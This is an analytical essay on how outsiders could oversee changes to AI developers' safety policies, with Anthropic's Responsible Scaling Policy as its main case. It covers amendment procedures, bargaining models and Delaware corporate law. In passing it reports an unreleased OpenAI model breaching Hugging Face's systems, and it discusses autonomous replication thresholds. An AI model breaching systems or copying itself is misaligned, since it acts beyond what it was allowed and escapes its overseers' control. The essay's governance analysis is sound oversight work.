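# Independent oversight of changes to AI developers' safety policies

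## What a safety policy is and who can change it

An AI developer's safety policy is a published document that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for, which safeguards it adds when it finds them, and when it holds a model back. Companies write these policies themselves and can change them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies.

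METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and provide for their own revision. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

The core of most policies is a set of if-then rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), if a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, OpenAI labels its capability "High". A novice here means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI does not deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A higher level, "Critical", covers models that could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI requires safeguards for these models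 during development as well, whether or not it plans to release them.

Much depends on how OpenAI interprets the words "meaningful" and "sufficiently". Such discretion is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

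### Compliance, judgment and amendment

People often conflate three questions about a safety policy: whether the company follows it, whether a decision under it was right, and who, if anyone, may change it. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 raised all three. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on August 7 OpenAI determined that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

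Checking compliance means comparing a developer's conduct with the text of its policy. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so an auditor could check whether each piece of work on Astra had them. OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until they met a stricter security standard.

Judgment is harder to audit than compliance. The rules leave so much to a company's discretion that it can follow every one and still decide badly. Two weeks, for example, may have been too short, or longer than the evidence warranted.

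Amending a safety policy means changing its text. OpenAI wrote that it intended "to involve external organizations" as its approach developed, but it did not give them a defined say over the result.

Outsiders can check a company's compliance with its safety policy and review its judgments without having any role in changing the policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a third party checks about once a year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. In some circumstances, external reviewers also comment publicly on the company's Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of how dangerous its models are. But a compliance reviewer applies the policy in force, so a company that loosens a rule and then acts on the new wording has complied.

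A company can also act more cautiously than its policy requires without changing the policy. In late November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI in research on future models. The July 2026 policy does not include this wait, so management can end it as easily as it began it unless Anthropic writes it into a rule.

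### Commitment and revision

An if-then rule is easy for a company to follow while no model is near the threshold. Following it becomes harder later, perhaps when a product is finished and a competitor is about to release its own. If the company can rewrite the rule at that point, the rule constrains it very little, and outsiders have no good reason to rely on it. The amount of money at stake has also grown. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and legal experts said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the demands of being a public company might cloud decisions that could hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model.

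In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew an unconditional promise that was central to its safety policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic states it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be correct, but competition was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic could have made a conditional promise instead, and it made the change before the situation it feared had arisen. Anyone who had relied on the older wording had no way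 to hold the company to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that voluntary commitments are not sufficient and wants legally enforceable standards, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

One argument for letting developers revise their policies is that little was known when the first ones appeared, and a policy fixed in 2023 would have kept two rules that Anthropic later reconsidered. The first required a comprehensive reassessment of a model after three months of accumulated improvements. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the period to six months because, according to its changelog, the shorter period had pushed teams towards frequent testing at the expense of better tests. The second made a certain level of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic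 later concluded that this level did not call for them.

It would also have blocked improvements. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. OpenAI reopened its framework in August 2026 because it judged the existing approach too narrow for its coming models. The measures it described, including stronger isolation of training environments and wider monitoring, were stricter than its earlier practice. A slow amendment procedure can delay changes like these while the models keep improving.

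Making rules hard to change may also make them vaguer, because a company that cannot correct a precise rule has a reason to avoid writing one. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to significant actions, including pauses in development, though they allow that this discretion may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty. They also found commitments that had weakened over time without clear justification. If a company does not publish a log of its changes with reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate correction from a retreat from a commitment.

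Companies can reduce the need for amendments by writing exceptions into their policies in advance. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. Readers know these conditions beforehand, but OpenAI still judges whether they are met, so the problem of self-interest moves from amending the rule to applying it.

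Both arguments can be right. The need for revision is a reason to keep the policy open to change, but it does not mean the company should decide every change alone.

### Loosening and tightening

A change loosens a safety policy if it permits something the old policy forbade or removes a duty. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, made such a change. Under one security standard, Anthropic already did not have to protect its models against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version extended this exception to sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it contributed little to the risks in question, which may justify the change, but the change still loosened the standard.

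A change tightens a safety policy if it forbids something the old policy permitted or adds a duty. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors, the power to approve the choice of external reviewers for Risk Reports. Before then, the company could choose reviewers without the trust's consent.

Distinguishing tightenings from loosenings is useful because an oversight arrangement could let tightenings through at once and require outside consent only for loosenings. Many real changes are hard to classify, however, and the July 2026 update to Anthropic's policy did both. Anthropic had promised to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff holding regular clearance. The update requires it to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the rest a lightly redacted version, which is a loosening. The update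 also requires Anthropic to disclose publicly, at a high level, when it redacts the public version. This is a tightening, although Anthropic notes that its previous report already met the standard.

The update also revised the threshold for automated AI research, which is meant to capture the point at which AI dramatically accelerates AI development. Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were steady but would have been far slower without AI tools. Some readers will see this as a loosening, because it narrows the trigger, and others as only a clarification of a question the old wording left open.

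The wording matters because once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must obtain an external review of any Risk Report that covers the model and whose public version omits information important to judging the risk. In a November 10, 2026 filing to the US securities regulator, Anthropic indicated that the threshold should be considered reached, according to *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article on Playtech.ro that relays Gizmodo's reporting. If that account is accurate, Anthropic reached the threshold in the same year that it edited the definition twice, in April and July. If a rule treats loosening a policy more strictly than tightening it, someone other than the drafter therefore needs to decide which kind of change each edit is.

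### Consultation, approval, veto and remand

An outside body can hold different powers over a change, such as the right to approve it or the right to be consulted, and companies often blur these when they describe "oversight". Anthropic's policy includes both. The company must consult its board and get the trust's approval when it selects external reviewers, but the board approves changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the trust.

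Suppose a company wants to conduct safety assessments every six months instead of every three, and an outside body thinks this is unwise. A right to be consulted lets the body object before the company decides, but the company can still make the change. The objection's influence depends largely on whether the body can publish it and whether the company has to respond.

If the body has a power of approval, the six-month rule takes effect only if the body agrees to it. A veto also lets the body stop the rule, but the rule takes effect unless the body objects, usually by a deadline. So if the body is understaffed or distracted and does nothing, the old rule stays in place under a power of approval, whereas the new rule replaces it under a veto.

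Remand is the power to send the proposal back, normally with reasons, without rewriting it. The body might ask for evidence that less frequent testing would miss nothing important, and the company might return with the same six-month interval and a better argument. The body could not impose a four-month interval instead, because that would require the power to decide the content of the rule, which is a much larger power than any of these.

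### Five questions about any arrangement

Insiders here are a company's executives, directors and employees. Outsiders do not work for the company, own its shares or depend on it for income. The answers to five questions show how much control an arrangement gives outsiders, in AI or any other industry that writes some of its own rules.

1. Who may propose a change? Outsiders who can only respond to the company's proposals may be able to stop a loosening, but they cannot start a tightening.

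2. Which changes does the arrangement cover? The substance of a policy may sit in several documents. Anthropic keeps its concrete safety goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses legal requirements, alongside its Preparedness Framework. Control over one document does not reach a rule that the company keeps in another.

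3. Who decides when insiders and outsiders disagree? Stelling and colleagues found it unclear in current policies who holds final decision or veto rights. One possible answer is a joint panel of insiders and outsiders that drafts changes, with an external body to settle its deadlocks.

4. Which rule applies in the meantime? Usually the existing text does. That favors caution when the company wants to loosen a rule. When outsiders want to tighten one, the same default lets the company go on releasing models under the weaker rule for as long as the dispute lasts.

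5. What makes the decision stick? A contract, a statute or a license can bind a company, and so, less reliably, can the prospect of public embarrassment. The answer also depends on exit, meaning the company's ability to leave the arrangement or replace it with a weaker one. A veto over policy changes gives little protection if the company can abolish the body that holds it.

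## A joint panel with an outside body to settle deadlocks

A joint panel of insiders and outsiders could draft changes to a safety policy and vote on them, and an outside body would settle deadlocks. The company would have to apply the result. No AI developer has adopted this design as a whole. Most of its parts appear in published proposals for AI ethics boards, for boards that oversee how companies use AI internally, and for private courts, and much of the rest comes from labor relations.

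### How a change would pass through the panel

The company can appoint the insiders but should not choose the outsiders, because it would be tempted to pick agreeable ones, and the temptation grows with the power of the seat. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), favor having a separate formation committee choose the first members, who then choose their successors. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. No member should be removed over the substance of a decision. As a cautionary case, they cite Google's external AI council, which Google shut down a week after announcing it, following staff petitions against two of its members.

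Funding also affects independence. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call for irrevocable funding and for fixed, staggered terms. Both sit on the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, so they are recommending their own board's model. Their proposal concerns a wholly external body, as does most of the analysis by Schuett and colleagues. Schuett and colleagues expect external boards to be more independent and internal ones to be better informed. A mixed panel is meant to combine these advantages, but its outside members may rely on the insiders for most of their information.

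If a panel of five insiders and five outsiders decides by a majority of those present, the five insiders can pass a change alone when one outsider is absent. Requiring a majority within each group prevents this but makes deadlock more likely. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to adopt some decisions if its majority or quorum requirement is too high. In this design, the outside body would settle such deadlocks.

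Any member of the panel may propose a change. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer currently propose changes to the policy, under a clause that Stelling and colleagues quoted in 2025. Schuett and colleagues would give an ethics board the weaker right to suggest amendments to a company's AI principles.

The panel then publishes the draft. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, shows why it should also list every change. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive safety policies and compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision. In 64% of cases, a reader of that account would not have learned what had changed and in which direction. In 30%, the account mentioned neither the commitment nor its general type. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers left weakenings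 out of their accounts more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). These percentages are estimates, because a language model did the first round of coding and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. They still support requiring a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts, with a list that labels each change as a loosening, a tightening or neither, so that readers are not left to work out which edits matter.

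After publication, the panel has a fixed period, perhaps sixty days, to take comments and vote. If it has not agreed by then, either side may refer the draft to the deciding body. The clearest precedent for this step comes from labor relations, where clothing companies and trade unions sent disputes about factory safety to binding arbitration under the Bangladesh Accord. US electricity regulation also has a tie-break for reliability standards that the industry cannot agree on.

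The deciding body hears both sides, rules by a deadline and publishes its reasons. Yoshino and Lemos want binding decisions with published reasoning, measured against standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, propose accepting written briefs from the public. They have in mind a court inside each company that would interpret the document describing how its models should behave, but briefs would be just as useful in a dispute over a safety policy.

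*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes a similar division of labor between insiders and outsiders. An internal team tests a new model and reports to an oversight board of independent experts or government officials, which decides whether the company's own staff may use the model. The board would therefore mostly apply existing rules, but it would also write at least one kind of rule, the policy on who may use the model and for what purpose.

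Emergencies need a separate route. A rule that limits who may use an unreleased model might prevent a company from defending itself against a cyberattack with that model. Management could change the rule at once, notify the panel the same day and publish the change as soon as it was safe. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the panel or the deciding body confirmed it. Legislatures often treat emergency regulations this way. Schuett and colleagues add that a board must be able to call its own urgent meetings, because one that meets only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency.

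### What the right to propose is worth

In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed how much power a proposer has when everyone else can only accept the proposal or keep the existing rule. Their model applies directly to safety policies. In an invented example, strictness runs from 0 to 10, the company's ideal rule is 3, the outsiders' ideal is 8, and each side prefers outcomes nearer its own ideal. A real policy has many dimensions.

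Suppose the existing rule is 6. A company acting alone would move it to 3. If the outsiders have a veto, they reject anything below 6 because they prefer 8, and the company doesn't want to go higher than 6. The rule therefore stays at 6, whichever side makes the proposals.

Now suppose the existing rule is 10, which is stricter than either side wants. The outsiders' ideal is 8, so they will accept anything down to 6, which is as far from 8 as 10 is. If only the company can propose, it offers 6. If only the outsiders can propose, they offer 8, and the company accepts because it prefers 8 to 10. The veto is equally strong in both cases, so the 2-point difference comes from the right to propose.

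Control of the proposals matters just as much when the existing rule is too weak. When the rule is at 1, it is 2 points below the company's ideal of 3. If the company controls the proposals, it proposes 3 and the outsiders accept. If the outsiders control them, they can ask for 5, which leaves the company no worse off because 5 is also 2 points from its ideal. The table gives the result for each arrangement. The last row covers a deciding body whose view could fall anywhere between 4 and 7.

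| Who controls the change | Existing rule 1 | Existing rule 6 | Existing rule 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Company proposes, outsiders can veto | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Outsiders propose, company can veto | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Deciding body chooses freely (average) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

On a joint panel where both sides can make proposals and neither can be outvoted, the result depends on bargaining. If the existing rule is 10 and there is no outside body to break a deadlock, the two sides would agree on something between 6 and 8.

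### What a deciding body changes

Suppose the rule that the deciding body thinks is right is equally likely to be any value between 4 and 7. The two sides know this range but not the exact value. If the body can choose any rule, it chooses the one it thinks is right, and the average result is 5.5.

Under final-offer arbitration, the body has to pick one of two complete offers and cannot write a compromise. The economist Henry Farber analyzed this procedure in 1980. Call the company's offer a and the outsiders' offer b. The body picks whichever is closer to its own view, so the company wins if that view falls below the midpoint, (a + b)/2. As long as the midpoint lies between 4 and 7, the company's chance of winning is

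p = ((a + b)/2 − 4) / 3

and the expected strictness of the rule is

E = pa + (1 − p)b.

A risk-neutral company wants E as low as possible. The derivative of E with respect to a is (a − 4)/3, which is zero at a = 4, so the company's best offer is 4 whatever the outsiders do. The outsiders want E as high as possible, and the derivative with respect to b is (7 − b)/3, so their best offer is 7. Each side then wins half the time, and the average is again 5.5.

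A few trial offers show why extreme positions do not help. If the outsiders offer 7 and the company asks for its ideal of 3, the company wins only a third of the time and the average rises to 5.67. If the company asks for 5 instead, it wins two thirds of the time, but it has conceded so much that the average is also 5.67.

Final-offer arbitration has the same average outcome but is riskier, because the rule ends up at either 4 or 7. That gives cautious parties a stronger reason to settle beforehand. The deciding body also doesn't have to draft technical text. But a safety policy contains many clauses, and the body might have to accept a bad one to get the better package. A free decision avoids this, but it works well only if the body forms its own view. If the body tends to split the difference, both sides gain by exaggerating. For example, if a company asks for 3, outsiders who demand 10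 instead of 8 would move the midpoint from 5.5 to 6.5.

Either procedure creates a problem when the existing rule is 6. Under a simple veto, the company is stuck at 6. With a deciding body, the company can refuse every proposal, refer the dispute and expect an average result of 5.5, which is half a point better for it and half a point worse for the outsiders. The outsiders know this, so they may concede 5.5 within the panel. The deciding body would then have weakened the rule without hearing a case. If the existing rule were 5, the outsiders would have the incentive to provoke a deadlock.

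A default rule helps only in part. Suppose a dispute takes six months and the resulting rule then lasts for eighteen. If the company's draft, with a strictness of 3, applies during the dispute, average strictness over the two years is about 4.9. If the existing rule, with a strictness of 6, applies instead, the average is about 5.6. Keeping the existing rule in force removes the company's incentive to prolong the dispute, but the company still gains by starting one because the average falls below 6.

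A stronger safeguard is to put a burden of proof on loosening. Suppose the deciding body may loosen the rule only if its own view is at least one point below the existing text, but may tighten it freely. Views between 5 and 6 then leave the rule at 6, and the average result rises from 5.5 to 5.67. The company still expects to gain from a deadlock, but less. The required margin would have to exceed about 1.7 points to remove that gain. At 2 points the body would never loosen this rule, which is a drawback if the rule is a mistake.

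The body's power to tighten a rule matters as much as the margin. If the body could only grant or refuse the company's request, with no burden of proof, the company would expect 5.33 and could never end up with a stricter rule than it started with. Outsiders should therefore be able to file a counterproposal whenever the company refers a dispute, so that the company takes some risk by referring it.

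In practice nobody can measure a margin of 1.7 points, so the company would have to meet the burden with evidence about the risks of the looser rule. The deciding body would also have to determine whether a disputed edit loosened the rule.

### Who should decide

All these results depend on the range of views the deciding body might hold. If the range ran from 5 to 8 instead of from 4 to 7, the average decision would be 6.5, and the company would lose by provoking a deadlock over a rule of 6. Both sides will therefore fight hard over who decides.

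Arbitrators are a flexible option because the two halves of the panel can choose them jointly, require technical knowledge and write a deadline into their appointment. Their independence is more doubtful, because an arbitrator who hopes to be hired again has a reason not to offend the parties. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) discusses a similar worry about proposals to license private verifiers of AI companies. Supporters expect such verifiers to be closer to the technology than any agency, and competition to keep their standards current. But verifiers hired by the developer may also compete to be lenient. Fixed terms and payment from a fund the company cannot withdraw would reduce this pressure on arbitrators.

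A government institute that tests AI models would know more about the subject, and its staff could hold security clearances. Stix and colleagues suggest drawing the members of their overseeing board from government agencies once models raise national security concerns. An institute would be independent of the company but not of the government, which may have its own reasons to want faster progress. Stix and colleagues expect that governments could come to see advanced AI as a project of national interest, and they list benefits a cooperative company might receive, such as energy supplies and physical protection for its data centers. A government in such a partnership would be poorly placed to judge impartially whether the company should slow down.

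A trust can be a permanent body with its own staff, which gives it time to learn how the company works. Its independence depends on how it is set up. Yoshino and Lemos call Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative but object that its trustees serve for only one year, that its governing agreement is not public and that shareholders keep the power to override it.

Courts are the most independent of these candidates but know the least about AI. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in corporate disputes, can already appoint a custodian to act as a director when a board is deadlocked. The law firm Morris James describes one such case, *Kleinberg v. Aharon*, in which a board of six had split and the company was close to collapse. When a panel cannot agree on a safety policy, by contrast, the company carries on under the old text. Courts can also be slow. In a 1950s Delaware dispute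 over the validity of a shareholder agreement, more than a year passed between the board meeting that started it and the first ruling. A court is better suited to enforcing the deciding body's rulings than to choosing how often a company should test for bioweapons capabilities.

Darmon and Reed would keep the decision inside the company, with a court of five to seven full-time employees. They argue that Meta's Oversight Board was too slow because it sat outside the company and its members worked part-time, and they count fewer than 250 cases in five years. This is a fair objection to an outside body that has to deal with billions of moderation decisions, but a much weaker one for safety policies, which rarely change. Zhu found nine published versions of Anthropic's policy, four of Google DeepMind's and two of OpenAI's. A court of the company's own employees also could not be neutral in a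 dispute between the company and outsiders.

A standing group of arbitrators therefore looks like the most workable choice if both sides select them, they serve fixed terms and a government institute can supply technical evidence. This combination is untested in AI.

### Binding a Delaware corporation

A company can promise to obey a deciding body, but corporate law limits how much authority its directors can hand over. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations. As the Delaware Court of Chancery noted in its *Moelis* opinion, section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company's business and affairs under the direction of its board, except where the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

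The Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956) shows the risk in an ordinary agreement. Shareholders who together owned most of an oil company had agreed that the directors representing them would vote as a bloc. The agreement designated eight agents, all of them directors, and required seven to agree on each position. If they could not, an arbitrator would decide. The court struck the agreement down because directors have a duty to use their own best judgment, and it objected specifically that an outsider might end up dictating the board's actions. A contract that sends a deadlock over safety policy to an arbitrator is open to the same objection.

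A court might still uphold the panel agreement because it would cover a single policy, while the oil company's agreement covered everything that could come before the board. But under the test that later courts took from *Abercrombie*, as McDermott Will & Emery summarize it, the issue is whether an agreement substantially limits directors' freedom on "matters of management policy". The conditions for releasing an AI developer's main product are surely such a matter.

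The charter is a safer place for the arrangement. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), two families each elected two directors of the supermarket company Giant Food. To prevent deadlocks, they amended the charter to create a single share with a face value of $10, no right to dividends and the power to elect a fifth director. The court upheld the arrangement and found "nothing inherently wrong" with a lawful device that stockholders had designed to break deadlocks. The tie-breaker was a director, who could weigh each question himself, and every voting stockholder had consented.

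Giant Food is also a warning about who is appointed to break ties. The tie-breaking share went to the company's own lawyer, who made himself the fifth director and for fourteen years never had to break a tie. In October 1964 he and one family voted their shares to approve a fifteen-year employment contract for him, and the board elected him president by three votes to two, with the other family's directors opposed. The tie-breaking share was legal, but its holder, who was meant to be neutral, had taken a job from one of the parties.

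Delaware law has also been more favorable to governance contracts since 2024. The *Moelis* opinion had invalidated a stockholder agreement that gave an investment bank's founder the right to approve many board decisions. Delaware's legislature responded by amending section 122 of the corporation law, effective August 1, 2024. A company may now agree to such terms with stockholders if the charter could lawfully contain them and they break no other mandatory rule, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling on January 20, 2026, but only because the challenge came too late. The court treated the disputed terms as at most voidable, so a long delay could defeat the claim (DLA Piper, 2026). It did not decide whether the terms were lawful (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

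The amendment fits this design poorly because it covers agreements with stockholders, and outsiders own no shares. A company might solve this by giving a trust a share like the one at Giant Food, with a vote but no claim on profits. The trust could then sign the agreement as a stockholder. No court has ruled on such an arrangement for a safety policy.

A trust with such a share could also elect directors but could not instruct them, because under *Abercrombie*, directors must use their own judgment. Stockholders have more freedom over their own votes. LexPlug's *Ringling Bros.-Barnum & Bailey Combined Shows Inc. v. Ringling* summarizes a 1947 dispute over the Ringling circus, in which a Delaware court accepted an agreement that let an arbitrator settle how two stockholders would vote and refused to count the votes one of them cast in breach. Founders who controlled an AI company could similarly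 promise to vote against any charter amendment that abolished the panel. That would make the panel harder to abolish without limiting the board's authority.

Even a valid contract has a limited effect. Schuett and colleagues point out that an external board cannot force a company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence of a breach is liability under the contract. A company with billions at stake can simply pay a modest penalty and proceed. They also mention contracts that would let the company's directors override a decision by the same majority the outside board reached. In a deadlock over safety policy, such a clause would give the company the final say.

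A statute avoids most of these difficulties. Directors have to manage the company within the law, so a legal duty to follow the deciding body would not take away any authority they are entitled to keep. A statute would also apply to developers that never volunteered. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes an independent body with statutory power to set and enforce standards for safety policies, backed by fines or by licenses that developers need before deployment. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* proposes supervised self-regulation, in which an industry body writes rules under public supervision, as US stock exchanges do. Either could include a joint panel. The obstacle is political, because a legislature has to pass the statute and can later repeal it.

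### Speed and secrecy

Companies will object that this procedure is too slow for AI. Sixty days in the panel and thirty before the deciding body add up to three months, and a competitor can release a new model in that time. Most of the delay would fall on changes that loosen the policy, because the company could still tighten it at once. Packages that contain both kinds of change would need to be split, so that the company could adopt the stricter clauses immediately while the panel considered the others.

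The harm from a delayed loosening depends on the rule. For Anthropic's old three-month reassessment rule, waiting another three months to change the interval would have been little more than a nuisance. Delay is far more expensive when the rule blocks the release of a finished product, and management will be tempted to call the situation an emergency. The lapse clause limits the damage only if management cannot reissue the same change when it expires. The clause also cannot undo an irreversible step. If the company releases a model's weights during the thirty days, restoring the old rule does not bring them back, so emergency powers should exclude releases.

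Delay is more dangerous when outsiders want to tighten a rule, because the company can release models under the old rule in the meantime. The deciding body could be able to order a temporary pause, but that would give it power over individual releases as well as the policy, and few companies would agree to that voluntarily. A more modest option is a shorter deadline for proposals that respond to a newly discovered danger.

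A company may be unable to explain why it wants to change a security rule without revealing a weakness to attackers, and the evidence behind a biological threshold could help someone build a weapon. The text of a rule usually reveals much less than the evidence for it, so the panel can publish its draft and keep the test results confidential. For outside experts who evaluate models, Stix and colleagues suggest nondisclosure agreements and, where necessary, having them work on the company's premises in a secure environment from which they cannot remove information. The same precautions could apply to panel members.

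These precautions have drawbacks. An outsider who has signed a broad nondisclosure agreement cannot warn the public, which removes much of the pressure on the company to listen. If members need a government clearance, the government can exclude a critic by refusing one. The company also still controls most of the information. Schuett and colleagues note that it may withhold evidence, present it selectively, supply it late or bury the important parts in long documents. They advise boards to check management's information against other sources, including internal auditors and trusted employees.

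Confidentiality agreements should protect specific technical details but leave panel members free to say that they disagree and, in general terms, why. If the company wants to redact part of a ruling, the deciding body should judge the request and disclose what kind of information it has removed. When the whole case for loosening a safety policy rests on secret evidence, the public cannot check the decision and can only judge whether the people who saw the evidence were independent of the company.

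## Anthropic: a trust that is consulted on changes

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board of directors then approves the changes "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust may object to a change, but it cannot stop one. This procedure appears in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and still appeared to be the latest version at the end of November.

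The policy also gives the public no time to comment on a draft. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, as long as it records the differences in a changelog. The same employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it, and approves decisions about developing and releasing models under it.

The changelog lists nine versions.

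| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Longer interval between assessments, less specific testing rules, new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs, end of the duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrower protection against insiders |
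| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | End of the unilateral promise to pause, new Risk Reports and safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Rewording of the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Larger role for the trust |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Second rewording of the automated research threshold, narrower circulation of unredacted reports |

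Five of these versions appeared within four and a half months in 2026, never more than 43 days apart. A joint panel with sixty days to consider each change would have received a new draft before finishing the previous one. The panel would have had to work faster or, more likely, Anthropic would have had to group its edits.

Some of the early changes relaxed rules that Anthropic had failed to follow. When it published version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after their three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to leave the required margin for a sixfold increase in scale, and the new version dropped the sixfold requirement. Anthropic disclosed these lapses voluntarily and judged that they posed minimal risk. A rule that a company cannot follow may be a bad rule,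 but it is awkward for the company that broke the rule to be the one that relaxes it.

### What needs the trust's approval

Anthropic only has to consult the trust on the policy itself, but it needs the trust's approval for some decisions under the policy. It needs approval for its choice of external reviewers for Risk Reports, and for any Risk Report in which it justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with its competitors.

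Anthropic calls this comparison "marginal risk analysis". A company using it argues that its models add relatively little danger, given the danger that other developers' models already pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the trust. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic also concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing high risk, the report must describe how Anthropic's safeguards compare with competitors' and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

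An outside check is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure can nearly always point to a more reckless competitor. However, the policy does not state who decides whether the comparison plays a "major role", and the executives who approve the report can avoid the requirement by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms. The trust's right of approval also exists only in the policy, so the board could remove it by amending the policy, which requires consulting the trust but not getting its consent.

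### The trust's power over the board

The trust has more influence over the policy through the directors it elects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, with the right to elect directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before listing its shares, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

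The trust could therefore replace directors who approved a looser rule it opposed, and the new directors could vote to restore the old one. In the meantime, Anthropic could train or release models under the looser rule. The trust also cannot tell directors how to vote, since Delaware law requires them to use their own judgment, and it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Removing directors is a drastic response to a disagreement over a clause, so if the trust uses this power at all, it is more likely to threaten removal than to carry it out.

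The trust has the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but it did not have a majority in early October, before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Directors elected by the trust held three of the seven seats, directors elected by other stockholders held three, and the trust's fourth seat was vacant. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the board had split between these two groups over the safety policy, Amodei could have proposed a change and then cast the deciding vote for it.

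The trust's position also depends on who can change its powers. Lawyers who worked on its design wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust, which they called a failsafe against the trustees' actions. The required supermajority would grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and the need for commitment increased.

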